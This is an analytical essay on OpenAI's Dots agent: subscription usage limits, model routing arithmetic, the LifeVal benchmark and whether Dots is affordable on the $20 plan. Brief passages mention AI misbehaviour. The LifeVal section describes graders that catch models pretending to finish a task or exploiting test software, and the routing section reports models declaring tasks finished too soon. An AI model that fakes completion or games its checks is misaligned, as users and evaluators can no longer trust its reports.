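Subscribers could learn more by recording how many tokens they use. If 5 million tokens move the meter by 25%, the whole allowance is about 20 million tokens of the same kind. They would need to use the same model, speed and mixture of new and cached text each time, since these all affect how much each token moves the meter. If many people repeated the same task before and after a change and all saw a similar jump in the percentage used, that would be good evidence of a cut. The users whose Grok Bot percentages doubled overnight came close to having this evidence, though they had not planned a test.

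Comparisons of how quickly allowances ran out were unreliable in late November, because OpenAI had released new models, corrected the meter, reset allowances and begun testing shared limits within about two weeks. Anyone who compared 1 December with the launch week would have seen their allowance run out faster even if OpenAI had not reduced it.

OpenAI does give subscribers some information in the Codex desktop app, where they can see their usage by model and may be able to sort recent chats by credits used. This helps them identify the task that used up their allowance, but it doesn't show how large the allowance was. The company was no more open about Chat's limits before the merger. In the forum thread *How are High Thinking limits calculated on ChatGPT Plus?*, the only official information one respondent could find was that ChatGPT shows the reset time when it is available.

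Subscribers also have a hard time disputing their recorded usage. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra says its support staff cannot investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit sooner than expected. The company had just miscounted most subscribers' usage for a week, so people have some reason to suspect that their recorded usage is wrong.

### How far the limits concerned Dots

Most of these changes had no direct effect on Dots. OpenAI restored the five-hour limit a month before the agent launched. When Sottiaux canceled the cut to the $200 plan, he wrote that usage of a dot would "continue to be separate" and that OpenAI would keep offering extended limits for dots "for now". A Pro subscriber's dot therefore did not use up their Codex allowance and could keep working after that allowance ran out.

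The changes mainly affected coding and the long tasks people give to Work. General chat became part of the dispute only with the shared allowance, which covers chat's more demanding settings. The complaints are therefore weak evidence of whether subscribers thought Dots was worth the money or whether OpenAI could afford to run it.

The cut to the $200 plan may have been indirectly connected to Dots, since Dots and Codex both need OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI announced both on the same day, and it may have wanted to free up machines for the agent. But there is no direct evidence of this, and a month later OpenAI raised the allowances for Work and Codex while keeping the extended limits for Dots.

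Work is more like Dots than Chat is. Like Dots, it carries out tasks in several steps, including on the web, and OpenAI limits it by tokens within a fixed monthly price. The company could do the same with Dots, which it added to the Plus plan on 2 December. But if a dot drew on the shared allowance, its background work could use up what a subscriber has for advanced chat and coding overnight.

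## Cheaper models and Dots on the $20 plan

OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, its strongest and most expensive model. The easiest way to make the agent cheaper was to use other models for some tasks. On 3 November the company announced a task router, software that sends easier tasks to cheaper models and harder ones to stronger models. Dots began using GPT-6.1 Terra, which needs less computing power, for some of its work.

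OpenAI added Terra to Work and Codex in ChatGPT on 26 October, for jobs such as writing, visual reasoning and operating a computer, according to its ChatGPT release notes. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. On 20 November, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing Dots on the $20 Plus plan. OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December.

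The company credited better "token efficiency", meaning the agent did the same work with fewer tokens. But an agent also becomes cheaper to run if each token costs less or a smaller model does the work. A model that needs fewer tokens uses less computing, whereas a company can cut its list prices at any time without reducing the computing involved.

### The arithmetic of routing

According to Forlini, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more challenging everyday tasks. Terra's ratio may be different, but one-seventh is a useful figure for an example. If Astra used to do all the work and a share r of it now goes to a model that costs one-seventh as much, then:

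new cost ÷ old cost = 1 − r + r/7

At r = 0.7, the 30% of the work that stays with Astra still costs 30% of the old total, and the other 70% now costs 10% of it, so the new total is 40% of the old one.

Some of the routed tasks will fail, and Astra will have to redo them. If a fraction f of the routed work fails, redoing it adds r × f to the cost.

| Share of work routed | No repeats | 10% repeated by Astra | 20% repeated by Astra |
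|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| 70% | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| 90% | 23% | 32% | 41% |
| 100% | 14% | 24% | 34% |

Routing tasks to a cheaper model saves money unless that model fails at more than six in seven of them. The greater danger is a failure that nobody notices, such as a refund request sent to the wrong store, because OpenAI may lose the customer even though it doesn't pay to redo the task.

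The share r has to be a share of the cost, not of the number of tasks. Suppose a dot does 70 easy tasks that cost $1 each on Astra and 30 hard ones that cost $3 each, for a total of $160. If the router sends all the easy tasks to the cheap model, they cost $10 instead of $70, and the total falls to $100. Moving 70% of the tasks therefore saves only 37.5% of the cost.

A router also saves much less if it switches models halfway through a task. A model cannot reuse the calculations that another model has stored, so Astra has to reprocess everything the cheaper model has gathered. In the earlier example of a 40-step task with caching, Astra cost $2.96 and GPT-6.1 Sol $0.44. If Sol does the first 20 steps and Astra the last 20, the task costs about $2.52, only 15% less than with Astra alone.

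The router therefore needs to estimate a task's difficulty at the start, which is hard, as Bai and colleagues found with software repairs. But a wrong estimate may not matter much on ordinary errands, since GPT-6.1 Sol passed almost as many of Koc and colleagues' everyday tasks as Astra did.

Failures can also come from the new models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early testers had seen the models get stuck in unproductive loops and declare tasks finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, a loop that doubled the 40-step task to 80 steps would raise its cost from $0.44 to $1.19, which is still less than half the cost of 40 steps on Astra without a loop.

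### What LifeVal measures

The one-seventh figure comes from *LifeVal*, an evaluation that OpenAI published on 2 November, the day before it announced the router. OpenAI says it tests how useful AI is for everyday chores, such as arranging childcare, handling money and filling in government forms.

OpenAI started from surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people which tasks they would most like a personal assistant to help with. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (박, 2026), a Korean analysis of the data behind OpenAI's charts, gives 169 tasks. *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article based on OpenAI's 16-page paper, gives 148 tasks and more than 3,800 people surveyed. The paper and the charts may use different versions of the LifeVal test.

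The tasks are much harder than asking for a recipe. In one, the model has to go through résumés and pick three candidates for a full-time nanny who knows first aid, doesn't smoke and will work for $25 to $30 an hour. In another, it has to find a flight from Chicago to Geneva on a particular date, with at most one stop, using the user's credit card points. The model can use a browser and has access to the user's past ChatGPT conversations, where it may have to find a detail such as a parent's recent diabetes diagnosis.

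Two graders, both built on GPT-5.6, score each attempt. One checks whether the model did the work, for example whether it bought a ticket or only pretended to. The other gives a zero to any attempt that takes a shortcut by exploiting the test software. Human experts also review the material in at least three rounds.

OpenAI averages the scores from several attempts at each task, then averages across tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, GPT-5.6 80.0% and GPT-6 Astra 80.6%. 박 warns that the score may include partial credit, so Astra did not necessarily complete 80.6% of the tasks. According to 凤凰网, Astra's main remaining weakness was wrong information or advice.

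LifeVal's cost figures are estimated API costs per attempt, so they reflect list prices rather than what OpenAI spends. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.5% at $20.04 per attempt, and GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at $9.65. OpenAI noted on its chart that GPT-5.6 performed about as well for roughly half the price.

The saving therefore looks larger when measured against Astra. One-seventh of Astra's $20.04 is $2.86, which would be a sevenfold saving over Astra but only a 3.4-fold saving over GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released in July. The $2.86 is a rough estimate, because OpenAI's ratio applies to the more challenging tasks and may use a different reasoning setting. The sevenfold figure is still the relevant one for a company that was running Dots on Astra, but it reflects Astra's high cost as much as progress in November.

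The saving in OpenAI's own costs could also be smaller than the saving at list price. Suppose that serving Astra costs the company 10% of the list price and serving Sol costs 25% (both figures are invented). A task listed at $7 on Astra would then cost OpenAI $0.70, and the same task listed at $1 on Sol would cost $0.25. Astra would cost OpenAI 2.8 times as much as Sol, although its list price is seven times as high. Moving 70% of the work from Astra to Sol would therefore reduce OpenAI's total cost to 55% of what it was, compared with 40% at list prices.

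Outsiders cannot check the result because OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks, the scoring code or the margins of error (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*). OpenAI also uses one of its models to grade the others, and it spent a year using the test to guide their development. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models would do on errands OpenAI did not choose.

### How fast prices are falling

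*GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, provides a better check. It compares the cost per task of four OpenAI models on the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of reasoning, knowledge and professional work. The costs are at list price, with each model on its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score compared with GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
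|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 6 points lower | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Same | $3.26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 5 points lower | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 1 point lower | $0.72 |

Between July and the end of September, the cost of a task on the Sol models fell by 64% while their score rose by five points, so the cost of a fixed level of capability fell by at least that much. At that pace, the cost would halve every eight weeks and fall tenfold in about six months, but 82 days of one company's prices are too little data to support such a forecast.

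This fall seems to have come mainly from lower prices, and very little of it came from the models writing less. GPT-6 Sol's token prices were half those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its cost per task was 47% lower, so the price cut explains almost all of the first drop. GPT-6.1 Sol then wrote 10% to 30% more output than GPT-6 Sol at the same price per token, yet cost 31% less per task. That saving must have come from input. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* reports that the company had halved the price of cached text, which is the likely reason.

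These price cuts may still reflect real savings. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI attributed the September cuts to better inference and caching. If that explanation is right, each token became cheaper to produce, which helps a subscription as much as using fewer tokens does.

Token efficiency may have mattered more in November, since the GPT-6.2 models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But output is only part of an agent's bill. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 27,000 output tokens per task for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting. At $50 per million, those tokens cost $1.35, or about 41% of the $3.26 cost per task. Cutting output by a quarter would therefore lower the bill by only about 10%, unless the model also took fewer steps and so reread less.

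OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the same day it launched Dots on Astra. Sol scored almost as well as Astra for less than a quarter of the cost. OpenAI may have wanted Astra's reliability for an agent with access to people's email and money, and a small difference on a test can matter more over a long task. Much of the saving that made the Plus launch affordable was probably available two months earlier, but OpenAI needed that time to learn which tasks it could safely give to a cheaper model.

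### Meta's tenfold target

Zuckerberg forecast that Meta would use computing ten times as efficiently within a year. That would require costs to fall by about 17% a month, halving every three and a half months. The Sol models' list prices fell faster than that over the summer, so the forecast is ambitious but not outlandish.

However, Zuckerberg was talking about the computing that Meta pays for, so Meta cannot reach its target by changing its prices. Artificial Analysis and LifeVal instead use the prices that developers pay.

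Cheaper models also don't reduce the cost of the virtual machine that Meta runs for each user. If machines made up a fifth of the cost of a user and their cost didn't change, a tenfold fall in the cost of inference would reduce the total to 28% of its original level, a 3.6-fold reduction. To cut the total tenfold, Meta would also have to run the machines more cheaply, for example by putting them to sleep more often. The same applies to Dots.

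### Dots on Plus

Dots came to Plus at no extra charge. OpenAI also added Business Standard, which is cheaper than the business plan that already had the agent, and opened Dots to subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Ortiz attributes the European delay to regulatory approvals, so the delay is not evidence about computing costs.

According to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news page, OpenAI has temporarily extended the amount of use that Plus, Pro and Business subscribers get, but tasks started in Codex or Work still count toward the plan's allowance at the normal rate. This limits how much of the most expensive work, such as coding and other long jobs, subscribers can do at the extended rate. Large organizations on the Enterprise plan can use dots free through 13 January 2027, after which OpenAI will charge them.

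Nobody can judge the economics of Dots on Plus from such temporary terms. A company has reason to be generous in the first weeks if it wants people to form a habit, and Ortiz writes that OpenAI hopes businesses will get hooked during the free period. The test with a small group of Plus subscribers was also short. The worldwide launch came only 12 days after Dent's report, which is probably too soon to learn how much people use an agent once the novelty has worn off.

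OpenAI withheld some features from Plus subscribers, including text messaging, which only eligible Pro subscribers can use to reach their dot. Plus subscribers do get a new activity screen that shows what their dot is doing in the background and lets them stop it. OpenAI saves money whenever they cancel a forgotten task.

### What $20 has to cover

The cheapest individual plan with Dots used to cost $100, five times the new $20 price. To keep the same profit margin, OpenAI would have to cut the cost of serving each user to one-fifth of what it was. If routing were the only saving and the cheaper model cost one-seventh as much to run, the router would have to send it 93% of the work.

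It does not have to rely on routing alone, because Plus subscribers may use the agent less than the "power users" on Pro. The table shows how much a Plus subscriber can use Dots, relative to someone on the $100 plan, before the cost takes a larger share of the price.

| Cost per task compared with before | Most a Plus subscriber can use, compared with a $100 subscriber |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% |
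| 40% (70% of work routed) | 50% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 14% (all work routed) | 140% |

The second row looks achievable, because someone who pays $100 for AI probably gives it more than twice as much work as someone who pays $20. OpenAI could also guarantee the result by capping Plus subscribers at a fifth of the usage that $100 subscribers get. The maximum cost of serving a Plus subscriber would then be a fifth of the maximum for a $100 subscriber, even if the models had not improved.

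Dots on Plus adds even less revenue per user than the fivefold drop in price suggests. Most people who get it were already paying $20 a month, and their bill doesn't change. Including Dots raises revenue only if it leads people to subscribe, stay longer or upgrade. If a Pro subscriber who wanted only Dots moves down to Plus, OpenAI loses $80 a month and needs four new Plus subscribers to replace it.

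The $20 also has to pay for Chat, Work and Codex, so suppose half of it is available for Dots. The next table shows roughly how many tasks $10 a month would cover, both for the average everyday task in the tests by Koc and colleagues and for a LifeVal task at the highest reasoning setting. The lower rows show how many it would cover if OpenAI spends a quarter or 15% of the list price, in line with the gross margins SemiAnalysis estimated.

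| OpenAI's cost as a share of list price | Everyday task, GPT-6 Astra | Everyday task, GPT-6.1 Sol | LifeVal task, GPT-6 Astra | LifeVal task, GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 45 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 25% | 35 | 182 | 2 | 14 |
| 15% | 59 | 303 | 3 | 23 |

A Plus subscriber could give a dot one everyday task a day on the cheaper model, and OpenAI would make money even at list price. One LifeVal task a week on GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $12.40 a month at list price, more than the $10 available, but $3.10 if OpenAI's own cost is a quarter of that. The same weekly task on Astra would cost about $22 a month even at a quarter of the list price, more than the whole subscription. OpenAI could therefore probably afford dots on Plus if cheaper models did most of the work, but not if Astra did all of it.

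The cap also has to depend on how many subscribers reach it. If light users cost OpenAI $4 a month each and 20% of subscribers reach the cap, OpenAI can set it at $34 a month and still spend an average of $10 per subscriber. The cap has to fall to $16 if half of subscribers reach it, and to $10 if they all do. An agent that works without being asked makes this harder, because even a casual user's dot can be busy all day.

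OpenAI could instead charge more. In its LifeVal survey, OpenAI asked people what they would pay for help with each task, and estimated that US consumers would pay $1.7 trillion a year for a perfect assistant to do them all, according to 凤凰网. That is more than $500 a month for every American adult. What people say they would pay for a perfect assistant is a poor guide to what they will pay for one that sometimes gives wrong advice, and OpenAI could hardly charge close to that much while Muse is free.

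### Whether people will use the savings up

Economists use the term "rebound effect" for extra use that reduces a saving, and there are signs of it with agents. Musk attributed Grok Bot's rising weekly use to its improving abilities. In November, OpenAI reported that use of ChatGPT's voice feature had nearly doubled since July, when it introduced a better voice model. Talking to a chatbot is not the same as running an agent, but OpenAI's subscribers did respond to an improved feature by using it more.

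Dots can also generate its own demand. Ortiz, who describes herself as having been one of the biggest sceptics of agents, set up a dot by clicking a tab in the app. Without further input, it began sending her notifications about things it had noticed, and they amazed her. OpenAI's own examples include jobs with no natural end, such as watching several websites for apartments within the user's budget and finding customers for a small business. The company plans to give dots their own email addresses and have them take notes in meetings, which will create more work for them.

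The savings so far are large enough to offset much of the growth in use. Based on the Sol models' list prices from July to September, the average subscriber's use would have had to reach 2.8 times its starting level within 82 days to cancel the fall in cost. A doubling in four months, as with voice, would not have been enough.

The difficulty of the tasks may matter more than their number. At list price, an attempt at a LifeVal task cost about 18 times as much with Astra as an average attempt at the everyday tasks that Koc and colleagues used, although part of the gap comes from LifeVal's higher reasoning setting. If people learn that a dot can find them a nanny, and start asking for that kind of help instead of help finding a restaurant, the increase in cost per task could outweigh a sevenfold saving.

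No company has published how much an average subscriber uses its agent, so the best evidence is what the companies have done. SpaceX cut Grok Bot's allowances within three weeks of opening it to $30 subscribers. OpenAI doubled several of its Pro limits in October and then offered Dots on the $20 plan with extra usage. For now, OpenAI's efficiency seems to be improving faster than use is growing, or at least the company is confident enough to bet on it. "Dead on arrival" was wrong about whether Dots could reach a cheaper plan. Whether Dots makes money on that plan depends on an allowance that OpenAI has not yet had to set.
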